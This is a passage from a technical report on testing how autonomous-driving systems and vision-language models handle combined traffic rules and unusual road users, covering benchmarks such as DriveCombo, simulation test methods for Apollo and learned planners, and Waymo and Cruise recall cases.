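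Before adapting anything to Fail2Drive, Huang and colleagues raised SimLingo's success rate, averaged over familiar and altered routes, from 67.2% to 80.0%, and that of another network, AutoMoT, from 64.0% to 82.0%. They then used records of runs on Fail2Drive to revise the skills, and the rates rose to 92.0% for SimLingo and 89.0% for AutoMoT. The earlier figures are better evidence of generalisation, because by the second test the developers had seen where the system failed. SimLingo's gain is also partly due to better sensing, since the full system adds lidar to a network that otherwise drives with one camera.

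## Question tests of combining traffic rules

Writing traffic rules into a guard by hand takes work, and the rules differ from place to place. Turning right at a red light is often legal in the United States but illegal in Singapore. A vision-language model, which reads images and text and answers in text, can use the rules as lawmakers wrote them. Its general training also covers ambulances and school buses, which may help it with road users that are rare in driving data.

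Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Driving with Regulation*, describe a decision module that works this way:

1. A vision-language model describes the scene and writes a search query.
2. A search program finds the most relevant sentences in local traffic laws, driving manuals and similar documents.
3. A language model judges whether each possible action, such as turning left while slowing down, would break a law or go against safety advice.
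4. The module keeps only the actions that pass both checks.

In other systems, a single model writes a reason and then outputs the vehicle's path, partly so people can see why the car acts as it does.

In a question test, researchers give a model a scene and ask what the driver should do. The model states a choice but does not drive, so the test leaves out timing, the reactions of other road users and the small errors that add up in closed-loop driving. The advantage is that researchers can choose exactly which rules apply.

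### How *DriveCombo* turns rules into scenes

*Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found that models did well on basic rules but had trouble with numbers and complex cases. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that focuses on rules that apply together. Its roughly 70,000 multiple-choice questions are based on the driving manuals and traffic codes of the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia.

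A language model splits the official text into single rules, each linking one situation to one action. It labels a rule "static" if signs, markings or other fixed conditions trigger it, and "dynamic" if other road users do. It also records the action and whether the rule allows, requires or forbids it. Rules about the same action are then paired, and a language model removes pairs that could not apply at the same place and time.

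For each remaining rule or pair, a language model writes a scene description and a question with four options. Software converts the description into a moving scene in the CARLA simulator and captures four images from the ego vehicle's front camera.

The labels determine the level of each question:

| Level | Rules involved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one rule | give way to an oncoming car that is already in the intersection |
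| 2 | two static rules | slow down at night, slow down for a curve |
| 3 | two dynamic rules | don't turn across an emergency vehicle, don't turn across a pedestrian |
| 4 | one static and one dynamic rule | a green arrow allows a right turn, but traffic from the left forbids it |
| 5 | one rule requires what another forbids | change lanes to turn right, don't force your way into a lane |

In the Level 4 example, a driver who waits breaks neither rule, so the example is not a conflict in this scheme. At Level 5, every choice breaks one of the two rules.

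### The order of priority

To settle conflicts, Ma and colleagues use an order that they set out in *Supplementary Material for DriveCombo*. From highest to lowest, it runs:

1. pedestrian safety
2. making way for emergency vehicles
3. instructions from people directing traffic
4. traffic lights
5. traffic signs
6. road markings
7. right of way between road users
8. defensive driving
9. emergency exceptions

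They cite China's road traffic law and its implementing regulations for this order, but apply the order to all five countries. The order also leaves some cases undecided. An ambulance and a police car on emergency calls are both in the second category, so the order does not determine which goes first.

Even when the ranking is clear, someone has to classify the rules. In one Level 5 question, a crash blocks the ego vehicle's lane, cones surround the site, and a solid line separates the lane from the next one. One rule forbids crossing the line, and the other requires drivers to change lanes when an accident or temporary traffic control changes the permitted route. The second rule takes priority if it counts as an instruction from people directing traffic, but not if it counts as an emergency exception.

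### A left turn with two reasons to wait

One Level 3 question resembles the ambulance example that opened this report. The ego vehicle is waiting at a green light to turn left at a four-way intersection. An emergency vehicle is coming from the opposite direction and going straight, while a pedestrian is crossing from the right. The options are to turn now, turn after the pedestrian has passed, turn after the emergency vehicle has passed, or wait for both.

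The correct answer is to wait for both. Each rule forbids the turn by itself, so the turn stays illegal until neither applies. The green signal allows the turn but doesn't require it. A model that applies only the pedestrian rule would choose the second option, and one that applies only the emergency rule would choose the third, so the wrong options can reveal which rule a model missed. (The wording is slightly careless. The emergency rule that the question cites covers vehicles approaching from the left, and this one is oncoming.)

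### Results for 14 models

None of the models in this table had trained on the benchmark. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 pro | 86.9% | 83.7% | 72.1% | 69.8% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.8% | 82.2% | 71.0% | 69.6% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 77.2% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 43.1% |
| GLM-4.5V | 80.4% | 78.5% | 69.5% | 68.2% | 41.9% |
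| Qwen3-VL 32B | 78.5% | 76.1% | 68.8% | 65.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3% | 72.1% | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.6% | 72.6% | 69.6% | 62.3% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.9% | 67.4% | 65.6% | 63.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.5% | 66.6% | 63.8% | 55.4% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 74.0% | 69.8% | 67.1% | 63.4% | 33.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.3% | 58.7% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.8% | 47.8% | 46.0% | 44.6% | 26.7% |
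| Llama 3.2 11B | 52.5% | 49.2% | 45.8% | 41.9% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 61.7% | 59.3% | 57.4% | 53.2% | 25.1% |

Thirty human drivers scored above 98% on 100 questions from each level. The strongest models tested date from 2025, so the model scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

At Levels 2 to 4, errors on single rules could explain the steady decline more simply than a weakness in combining rules, which is how Ma and colleagues read it. If GPT-5 pro gets a single rule right 87% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get two rules right about 76% of the time. It scored between 70% and 84%. Ten of the 14 models beat this estimate at all three levels, although lucky guesses account for some of that.

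Questions with more rules fit the same pattern. With five compatible rules, GPT-5 pro scored between 55% and 61%, compared with an estimate of 50%. A model has more chances to miss a rule when a question involves more of them, but there is little sign that compatible rules become harder to apply because they occur together.

The drop at Level 5 is much too large for this explanation. Some of it may come from vagueness rather than conflict, because the instructions for writing Level 5 questions also ask for borderline scenes that do not fully satisfy any single rule. The human scores suggest that the questions are still answerable, though.

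People scored 98% on the test, which they could not have done if its answer key contained many errors. Errors were a concern because three language models checked every question, but people checked only 5% of those that passed. There is also an error in a worked example in the question-writing instructions, where an ambulance approaches from behind. The key marks "maintain the current speed" as correct, while the explanation supports pulling over.

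GPT-5 pro was one of the three checkers and had to approve each marked answer, but it chose that answer in only 44% of Level 5 questions. Accepting an answer that comes with an explanation is evidently easier than finding it.

Poor vision explains only a small part of the errors. When a written description replaced the images, GPT-5 pro's score rose from 69.8% to 75.8% at Level 4 and from 44.2% to 47.4% at Level 5.

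### What fine-tuning changed

Ma and colleagues tried three ways to improve five of the weaker models: asking for step-by-step reasoning, supplying passages from the rule books, and fine-tuning, which means further training on the benchmark's own questions. They added these one after another. The results for Qwen3-VL 8B, the best of the five, were:

| Version | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
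|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.5% | 66.6% | 63.8% | 55.4% | 35.0% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 74.0% | 67.2% | 65.3% | 57.6% | 36.8% |
| With rule-book passages as well | 75.8% | 69.1% | 68.4% | 59.7% | 40.9% |
| With fine-tuning as well | 90.3% | 89.8% | 83.7% | 78.7% | 60.2% |

Fine-tuning helped far more than the other two methods. It contributed 24.3 points of the paper's headline gain of 29.7 for Llama 3.2, with the other two contributing the remaining 5.4.

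These gains are not evidence of compositional generalisation. The training set contained every individual rule and 80% of the test samples, and models were tested on the remaining 20%. Ma and colleagues do not describe keeping any pair of rules out of training. A model could therefore train on a question about an emergency vehicle and a pedestrian, then be tested on the same two rules in another scene. Testing whether a model can handle a new combination would require excluding every question that joins those two rules from training. The gain at Level 5 may also partly reflect learning the order of priority, which determines all the answers.

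Fine-tuning on the questions also brought planned paths closer to those of human drivers in nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. The paper reports that LLaVA-1.6's average error fell from 3.24 to 2.68 metres, or 17.3%. But the fine-tuned model's errors at one, two and three seconds average 2.83 metres, an improvement of about 13%. Fine-tuning on the earlier questions from Wei and colleagues had already reduced the error to 2.91 metres, so the questions about combined rules added little. This was an open-loop test of distance, which is weak evidence about yielding.

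A small closed-loop test used 15 routes built from the benchmark's scenes. UniAD, one of the systems in Fail2Drive, had a Driving Score of 27.6 on these routes, compared with 45.8 on Bench2Drive. This suggests that the scenes are hard to drive, but UniAD was not trained on the questions, so the test does not show whether such training would help.

### *LogiCity*'s quiz for people and language models

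In 2024, *LogiCity* gave people and language models 117 questions about what a road user in its simulated city would do next. The questions listed all the true facts in words, so answering them didn't require vision, but they left out the rules. Each language model had to infer the rules from five worked examples, while the people could read more.

| | Slow | Normal | Fast | Stop | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
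| People | 95% | 93% | 48% | 83% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 84% | 80% | 32% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 58% | 25% | 2% | 40% |
| Random choice | 21% | 24% | 29% | 27% | 25% |

GPT-4o tended to rely on everyday assumptions, such as that reckless cars always drive fast. In this city, a reckless road user goes fast only if someone is at an intersection and no rule requires it to stop or slow down. The assumption therefore gives the right answer in many "fast" cases but the wrong one when the car should stop. People made the opposite mistake of inferring stopping rules that were too general, which lowered their score on "fast" cases.

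These scores are from older models, and nobody seems to have published results for newer models on the same questions. *DriveCombo* is the most similar later test, but its questions depend on real traffic rules that a model may already know, so comparing the two sets of scores cannot measure progress.

### Whether the answers matter for driving

A model can give the right answer on any of these tests and still drive badly, and there is now direct evidence for this.

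In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities on recorded scenes. They asked the models which road users affect the ego vehicle now, which could soon affect it, and which are irrelevant. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models specialised for driving scored between 2 and 34 points lower than the general models they were built on.

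The researchers also asked the models for the path the vehicle should take if something in the scene were different, such as a red light instead of a green one. Many models overreacted to the change or kept to their original path. The researchers found no statistical relation between a model's accuracy on the questions and its accuracy on the paths. They tested too few models to rule out a moderate relation, but a strong one is unlikely.

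Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed what four driving models had written before they chose a path. For example, they replaced "stop to yield to the pedestrian" with a statement that the way was clear. To separate meaning from wording, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

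effect of meaning = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase

The effect was small compared with that of blanking the cameras, but that is a drastic change, so the written reasons may still have some influence. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) reports a similar result for models trained with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning barely changed the planning scores, while removing information about the vehicle's own motion and route lowered them sharply.

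A wrong answer on a question test can still help identify a model's fault. If the question gives all the facts of the situation, the error can't come from the model's cameras or steering, so the model either doesn't know the rule or fails to apply it. Cai and colleagues separated these two faults by supplying the relevant laws. In hard cases with at least three rules, GPT-4o's accuracy in judging whether actions were legal rose from 86% to 95%, so most of its errors came from missing knowledge. Their full system, which also guides the model's reasoning, reached 99%. There were only 60 such cases, and they were not designed around conflicts like those at Level 5.

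A wrong answer also reveals little about driving if the path barely depends on the written reason, because the model may still yield. Answers matter most in a design like that of Cai and colleagues, where they decide which actions remain available. In their road trial in Los Angeles, a person drove while the system ran without controlling the car. The system took about one second per decision, or two with detailed reasons. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in one second, so the system could help choose a manoeuvre but would be too slow to brake for a pedestrian who suddenly steps out.

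## Searching the space of combinations systematically

*DriveCombo* builds hard questions by pairing traffic rules. Testers can pair road users in a similar way and then let the system drive. They have to be selective, because the 96 kinds of road user in the opening count, each defined by type, arm and movement, already give about 79 million combinations.

### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing, or t-way testing, assumes that most failures depend on only a few factors at once. The tester chooses a set of scenes in which every group of t kinds occurs together at least once. For pairs, t is 2. The 96 kinds form

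96 × 97 / 2 = 4,656

pairs, including pairs of the same kind. A scene with five road users contains at most 10 different pairs, so the tester needs at least 466 scenes. (The true minimum is a little higher, because a scene with two road users of the same kind contains fewer than 10 different pairs.) Larger groups cost much more:

| What must occur together | Groups to cover | Most per scene | Scenes, at least | Time at 10 seconds each |
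|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 4,656 | 10 | 466 | 1.3 hours |
| Every three | 152,096 | 10 | 15,210 | 42 hours |
| Every four | 3,764,376 | 5 | 752,876 | 87 days |

Testing every pair of other road users could expose a planner that stops for an ambulance alone but drives on when a police car is also there. It can miss the four-car tie, which needs three vehicles besides the ego vehicle, because each pair of those three can appear in a different scene, where an empty arm of the junction lets somebody go first. Testing every combination of three would include the tie, provided that the ego vehicle also goes straight on.

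In large scenes, other road users can also mask the effect of the pair being tested. If a pedestrian is standing in the intersection, the ego vehicle has to stop whatever the ambulance and the police car do. The scene counts as covering that pair, but a correct stop doesn't show whether the ego vehicle can handle it. Running each pair in its own scene takes 4,656 scenes, or about 13 hours, and the results are much easier to interpret. For a tester interested in yielding, that seems worth the extra time.

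Distances and speeds are harder to cover because they vary continuously. With three distances and three speeds, the 96 kinds become 864, and covering their pairs takes at least 37,368 scenes, or about four days. That is feasible, but testing only three distances could miss a failure that occurs in a narrow range of distances.

### Recording which combinations are new

A pair-covering test provides little evidence about generalisation unless the tester knows which pairs occurred in training. Testers can use scene graphs to record those pairs. A scene graph has a node for each road user and lane, and labelled links for relations such as "in this lane" or "to the left of". Two scenes with the same graph count as the same combination, even if the weather differs. Woodlief and colleagues based a coverage measure called S3C on this idea.

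Software flags unseen combinations before a test by converting every training scene into a graph, storing the graphs, and looking up each test scene among them. An ambulance to the left of a police car is new if no stored graph contains that link, however often the two vehicles appear separately. The same lookup could run during driving, so that the vehicle slows down when a scene's graph is unfamiliar.

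The flag's usefulness depends on how much detail the graph contains. If the graph records only how many road users of each type are present, many new situations will look familiar. If it also records arms and movements, a large share of ordinary traffic may look new. Checking each pair and the relation between them is a reasonable compromise, though it can miss the four-car tie for the same reason pair testing does.

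The flag also depends on perception. A graph built from the output of the *LogiCity* network that missed most ambulances and police cars would usually lack the pairing that should trigger the flag. A flag does not mean that the planner will fail, because many new scenes require a familiar decision.

### Finding the hardest moment to go

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) look for the few simple situations in which a wrong decision is most likely, instead of listing combinations. They divide driving into following a road, merging and crossing, as Bozga and Sifakis do in their proof, and count a lane change as a merge.

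They justify such small scenes with three simplifications: the applicable traffic rules depend on the type of road or junction, a driver can react only to what is in view, and each vehicle is responsible only for the space the rules give it. A critical test then needs the ego vehicle, one car arriving on a conflicting path, and one car ahead on the far side of the junction.

The riskiest moment comes when the ego vehicle stops waiting and starts to go. At a crossing with a yield sign, going is safe if two conditions hold:

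speed limit × time to clear the crossing ≤ distance of the arriving car

braking distance from the exit speed ≤ free road beyond the crossing

The first condition assumes that the arriving car drives at the speed limit and doesn't slow down. The second assumes that the car ahead is standing still.

In the tests, the crossing was 24 metres long and the speed limit was 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second. From a standstill, the open-source driving system Apollo needs about 5.4 seconds to clear the crossing. At the speed limit, an arriving car covers 120 metres in that time, so the car must be at least that far away for Apollo to go. Apollo leaves the crossing at about 9 metres per second and needs another 15.4 metres to stop. In the hardest case where Apollo can still go, the arriving car is therefore 120 metres away and there are 15.4 metres of free road beyond the crossing.

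For a merge, the arriving car also needs room to brake behind the ego vehicle, which adds 59.5 metres with Apollo's brakes. Li and colleagues calculated the critical distances for each autopilot and starting speed, then varied both distances around them. They began with 40-metre steps and used smaller ones where the autopilot switched from waiting to going. At merges and yield signs, the ego vehicle always started far enough back to stop in time, so it could avoid a failure by waiting.

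### What four open autopilots did

The tests covered Apollo, Autoware (another open-source system) and the autopilots built into the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. Of 14,506 tests, 3,962 (27.3%) revealed a defect.

| Manoeuvre | Tests | Any defect | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging at a yield sign | 4,687 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 21.5% | 6.8% |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 50.2% | 6.1% |
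| Crossing at traffic lights | 230 | 34.8% | none |

At yield signs, most defects were violations of two rules: two vehicles must not be in the crossing at once, and the ego vehicle must not stop inside it. Apollo broke at least one of them in 55% of its tests but never collided. The LGSVL autopilot broke them in 45% and collided in another 13%. From a standstill, Apollo started to cross safely only when the arriving car was 250 metres away, about twice the distance it needed in theory. When the car was between 120 and 240 metres away, Apollo entered the crossing while the other car was still in it.

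Li and colleagues deliberately concentrated their tests where failures were likely, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary traffic. Each autopilot also faced a somewhat different set of tests. A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean that an autopilot drives well. Autoware had no defects in lane changes because it stayed in its lane in all 381 tests.

Apollo's merging results show how narrow a dangerous range can be. All eight of its collisions occurred when it started from a standstill with the arriving car 90 metres away. It waited when the car was 85 metres away, and it did not collide at 95 metres. Tests at only 80 and 120 metres would have missed all the collisions.

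More room ahead made those merges worse. With the arriving car 90 metres away, Apollo merged safely when the next car ahead was between 5 and 30 metres away, but collided when it was at least 90 metres ahead.

Li and colleagues argue that a rational driver who can go safely in a hard case can also go safely in every easier one, so a tester needs only the hardest cases. Apollo did not behave that way, which is a problem for the method as well as for Apollo. The researchers reasonably treat such anomalies as defects that make an autopilot hard to test, but the anomalies also mean that passing the hardest cases does not prove much unless the tester checks some easier ones too.

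All four autopilots make decisions with conventional modular systems, so their failures are weak evidence about learned rules. A follow-up, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to four learned end-to-end systems: InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. All four learned systems had safety problems, including collisions, traffic violations and unintended changes of route. CARLA's standard leaderboard, by comparison, could not separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones.

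Neither study looked for unseen combinations of road users. The 2024 tests used only cars, with one arriving car at a time, and left four-way intersections and roundabouts for later work.

### When simple scenes are enough

Testing three vehicles at a time makes sense only if safety in small scenes carries over to large ones. In Bozga and Sifakis's proof, each vehicle has a "free space", a stretch of its route within which it can always stop. A vehicle may extend that space across a junction only if the other vehicles' spaces stay clear of it. The spaces then never overlap, so no two vehicles collide, however many there are.

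The proof depends on several conditions:

- Every vehicle starts in a safe state, obeys the traffic rules and follows one of the proved driving policies.
- Ordinary road separates the junctions, so a driver never has more than one of them in view.
- A driver's view never shrinks from one moment to the next.
- Speed limits do not rise on the way to a junction.
- No two vehicles stop at the same instant at an all-way stop.

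City traffic routinely breaks these conditions. A bus that pulls out can block the view of a side road. Two intersections may be close together, which caused trouble for the learners trained by Kurzer and colleagues. An ambulance on an emergency call may legally cross on red, but the proof assumes it will wait. For the all-way stop, Bozga and Sifakis suggest a fixed order of priority between the entries, similar to the priority numbers in *LogiCity*.

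A vehicle can also pass Li and colleagues' crossing test without meeting the conditions of their proof. The test requires 120 metres between Apollo and the arriving car, but the proof requires about 180 metres because it also leaves the arriving car room to brake. If Apollo crosses safely with a gap of 130 metres, it passes the test, but the proof does not cover that crossing.

The reduction to three vehicles is the weakest step in the argument when applied to learned planners. The autopilot in the proof has a component that discards every other vehicle before the autopilot chooses an action. A learned planner usually receives the whole scene, and several of the prediction and planning models described earlier changed their behaviour when researchers deleted irrelevant traffic. Such a planner could yield correctly to a lone car but fail to yield when five harmless cars are parked nearby.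 A tester can check for this by repeating each critical case with extra road users that should not affect the decision. If the decision changes, the results from small scenes do not carry over to larger ones.

### Changing a scene until the system fails

Li and colleagues calculate in advance where an autopilot should switch from waiting to going. Bulat and colleagues measure where it actually does. Each of their failure-boundary profiles changes one factor, such as the width of a passage, and keeps the rest of the scene fixed. They plot two curves:

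- commitment, the share of runs in which the system tries to go through
- competence, the share of runs in which it gets through without contact

Each curve has a boundary where it crosses 50%. If a system often commits where it rarely succeeds, its decisions to commit do not match what it can do.

In one series, two parked cars narrow the road from 3.64 metres to nothing. TFv6 had a commitment boundary of 2.82 metres and a competence boundary of 2.84, so it mostly tried gaps it could manage. BridgeDrive tried every gap, including the closed one, but got through cleanly only when the gap was at least about 2.90 metres wide. Both had done well on Fail2Drive, where their success rates did not show this difference.

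To summarise the results, Bulat and colleagues calculate

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of passable cases passed cleanly + share of impassable cases in which the system stops)

A system that always stops scores 0.50, and one that always goes scores at most 0.50. The table covers the parked cars and two series of left turns across oncoming traffic. For PlanT 2.0, it shows the best of the three trained versions.

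| System | Driving Score | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 79.8 | 0.74 |
| TFv6 | 75.5 | 0.60 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 72.6 | 0.56 |
| TransFuser++ | 59.5 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 |
| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 |

Four of the six learned systems did worse than a vehicle that never moves. However, the summary is based on only three series, and the intervals for systems ranked next to each other overlap, so the order in the middle of the ranking is unreliable.

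The left turns are closest to yielding. The researchers measured how long traffic actually left the crossing free, and counted a gap as usable only if it was long enough to cross from a standstill plus the half-second margin, about two seconds in total. Every system went whenever the gap was usable. But most learned systems also went when it was too short, so their correct decisions to go are not evidence that they were judging the gap.

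A clear competence boundary was also hard to find. When the oncoming cars varied in speed, TFv6's boundary was estimated at 2.87 seconds, with a 95% interval of 1.54 to 6.61 seconds. As with Apollo's merges, easier situations were not reliably safer, and TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo collided at easy gaps as well as hard ones.

The same method revealed a side effect of further training a warehouse robot. The researchers trained the robot's whole network on two types of obstacle and tested it on a third. Clean passes through passable gaps rose from 11 of 35 to all 35, but the robot went from stopping at all 15 blocked gaps to stopping at none. Both the improvement and the damage carried over to the new obstacles, but an average success rate over passable gaps would have shown only the improvement.

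Profiles take a lot of computing time. Running all seven driving systems took roughly 220 hours on one graphics processor, and each series changes only one factor. A series of twelve values with three runs each takes 36 runs per system. Crossing two such factors would take 432 runs per system, which is still far from a search over mixtures of traffic.

### Whose failure is it?

Adversarial search controls one of the other vehicles and looks for movements that cause a collision. It finds crashes quickly, but many may be impossible to avoid. For example, almost no driver could avoid a car that swerves into the lane two metres ahead.

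Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, address this with a method called CARS, which works in four steps:

1. It scores the surrounding vehicles by how likely each is to create a conflict, based on distance, closing speed and similar measures, and picks the highest. It can switch to another vehicle if that one scores highest for five time steps in a row.
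2. A generative model trained on recorded traffic produces the chosen vehicle's movements. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to approach the tested vehicle and collide.
3. After a collision, the method replays the opponent's path unchanged but replaces the tested system with a reference driver, who follows the same route and can brake.
4. If the reference driver avoids the collision, the method attributes it to the tested system.

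The reference comes from UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which compares a vehicle with a "careful and competent" human driver. The main reference model here is the Fuzzy Safety Model, which brakes harder as the danger grows. The table shows the share of generated collisions that each of three reference models would have avoided.

| Reference model | City streets (nuScenes) | Chinese highways | German roundabouts |
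|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 88.7% | 76.4% | 57.5% |
| Japanese reference driver | 79.7% | 63.8% | 52.0% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 97.1% | 80.9% | 70.7% |

On city streets, all three models would have avoided 73.8% of the collisions, and none of them would have avoided another 2.2%. The best earlier generator in the comparison reached 44.8% with the Fuzzy Safety Model. CARS also worked against two planners it had not trained against, reaching 87.8% and 86.0%.

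These are good results for the test generator, but they don't show how safe the planners are, because the percentages count only runs that ended in a collision. The lower figure for roundabouts should also be interpreted cautiously. Xiao and colleagues point out that their reference drivers only brake, which leaves few ways to avoid a collision when vehicles approach from the side, as they do at intersections.

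CARS counts a collision as "attributable" to the tested system if a careful driver could have braked in time, even if another car ran a red light and the tested vehicle had priority. This standard is sensible for collision avoidance and would catch the failure in Fail2Drive's RightOfWay class, but it does not show whether a planner can identify who has priority. CARS also controls one opponent at a time, and all the road users are vehicles, so it does not yet search for dangerous combinations in which two road users contribute to the conflict.

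### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a planner drives 300 independent random scenes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper bound:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.0099

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs.

The bound applies only to the distribution the tester drew the scenes from. If an ambulance meets a police car in one scene out of 10,000, a planner that fails every time they meet still has a 97% chance of passing all 300 runs. To get the same bound for that pair, the tester has to draw 300 scenes that contain it, with varied positions and speeds. Testing all 4,656 pairs this way takes about 1.4 million runs, or 162 days on one simulator. Even then, a planner that fails 1% of the time with every pair would pass all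 300 runs for about 228 pairs.

The formula does not work for scenes that are not sampled at random, such as the 466 scenes of a pair-covering set, the critical cases of Li and colleagues, or the collisions that CARS generates. These methods are better than random sampling at finding failures, but they cannot be used to estimate how often failures will occur. Repeating a run with the same settings adds little information because the results are not independent. If developers fix a planner after seeing where it failed, they need fresh scenes for the next estimate.

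### What the standards ask for

No general standard requires developers to test every pair of road users. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a planner misjudges an unusual scene. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and calls for developers to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. An untested pairing of an ambulance and a police car could be one of the unknown scenarios. Developers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and methods such as pair coverage can support that argument.

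ISO 34502 is more specific. For traffic hazards, it builds scenarios by combining the shape of the road, the ego vehicle's manoeuvre, and the positions and movements of the vehicles around it. It then judges whether the collision was preventable using a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark, much like the reference driver in CARS. But the framework only covers limited-access highways, which have no pedestrians and no crossing traffic to yield to.

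## Evidence from vehicles on public roads

Driverless taxis meet crossing traffic, school buses and police officers every day, and their operators sometimes have to explain the taxis' mistakes in public. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Operators of driverless fleets usually fix the defect with a software update, often before they file the report, and describe in the report what went wrong.

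These descriptions are useful because they explain decisions that vehicles made on real roads, although the companies at fault write them. Few describe a combination of road users that was new to the vehicle, such as an ambulance and a police car together. More often, a single road user did something unusual, or two rules required opposite actions.

### One school bus and two rules

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights, and stay stopped. Waymo's vehicles had features to keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a vehicle stopped or stopping for a school bus could classify itself as blocking that bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

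Both behaviours had existed for some time without this problem, which started when Waymo changed how its software predicted what other road users intended to do.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with the new prediction method |
| mid-September | most of the fleet has it |
| 22 September | first known case: a vehicle slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
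| 25 September to 14 November | police and school authorities issue 12 citations linked to the fault |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

A stopped school bus is a single road user to which two rules apply, much like the conflicts at Level 5 of *DriveCombo*, so it is not an unseen combination. Some cases may have involved a second priority vehicle, such as a city bus waiting behind the Waymo, but the company does not say how many.

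A guard like the one on TFv6, with a rule for school buses added, would have kept the car stopped, but such a guard can never make a car move out of an ambulance's way. An operator that wants both behaviours has to decide which takes priority. Waymo changed its rule so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus, although the update also contained other improvements around school buses that Waymo did not describe.

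Tests of the decision module alone could easily have missed the fault, because the two rules already conflicted in August but the conflict only appeared when the predictions were different.

It is unclear how much the fix helped. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. If the conflict between rules had been the only cause, and the fix had removed it, the incidents should have nearly stopped.

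At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus in Austin one morning in January 2026. The Waymo then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

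The vehicle had therefore applied the right rule before it received false information. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, which is some evidence of how well people follow this rule, but not of whether the software had learned it.

### A speeding car in the turning lane

Cruise, a General Motors company that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, had a collision in June 2022 that began as an ordinary left turn across oncoming traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) gives the sequence:

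1. The Cruise vehicle started to turn left. An oncoming car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph.
2. The software predicted that the car would turn right. Both vehicles would then have entered the same side street, with a risk of a head-on collision.
3. A safety feature called the "reflexive planner" braked hard, and the Cruise vehicle stopped partway through its turn.
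4. The oncoming car left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the rear right side of the Cruise vehicle.

Each element was ordinary enough: a left turn, a car in a turning lane, a driver above the speed limit. What was unusual was that the oncoming car's lane suggested one movement and its speed another. For a right turn with a radius of 15 metres, 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) would need a sideways acceleration of

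17.9² / 15 = 21 metres per second squared

That is more than twice the acceleration of gravity, which ordinary tyres cannot provide, so the driver would have had to brake hard before turning. The speed was therefore evidence against the predicted right turn. Cruise argued, fairly, that the lane was a reasonable indication of a right turn, and the police were fair to put most of the blame on the other driver.

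Speed also matters for the decision to start the turn. The crossing condition of Li, Sifakis and colleagues assumes that the oncoming car keeps to the speed limit. If a left turn takes 5 seconds and the oncoming car is 60 metres away, a car travelling at 25 mph arrives after 5.4 seconds, so the turn is just safe. At 40 mph it arrives after 3.4 seconds, before the turn is finished. Cruise did not publish the actual distance, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its vehicle should have waited.

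This case is closer to the RightOfWay class in Fail2Drive, where a familiar kind of vehicle does something that another kind usually does. Only one other road user mattered, so the combination was not new in the sense of an unfamiliar mixture of traffic.

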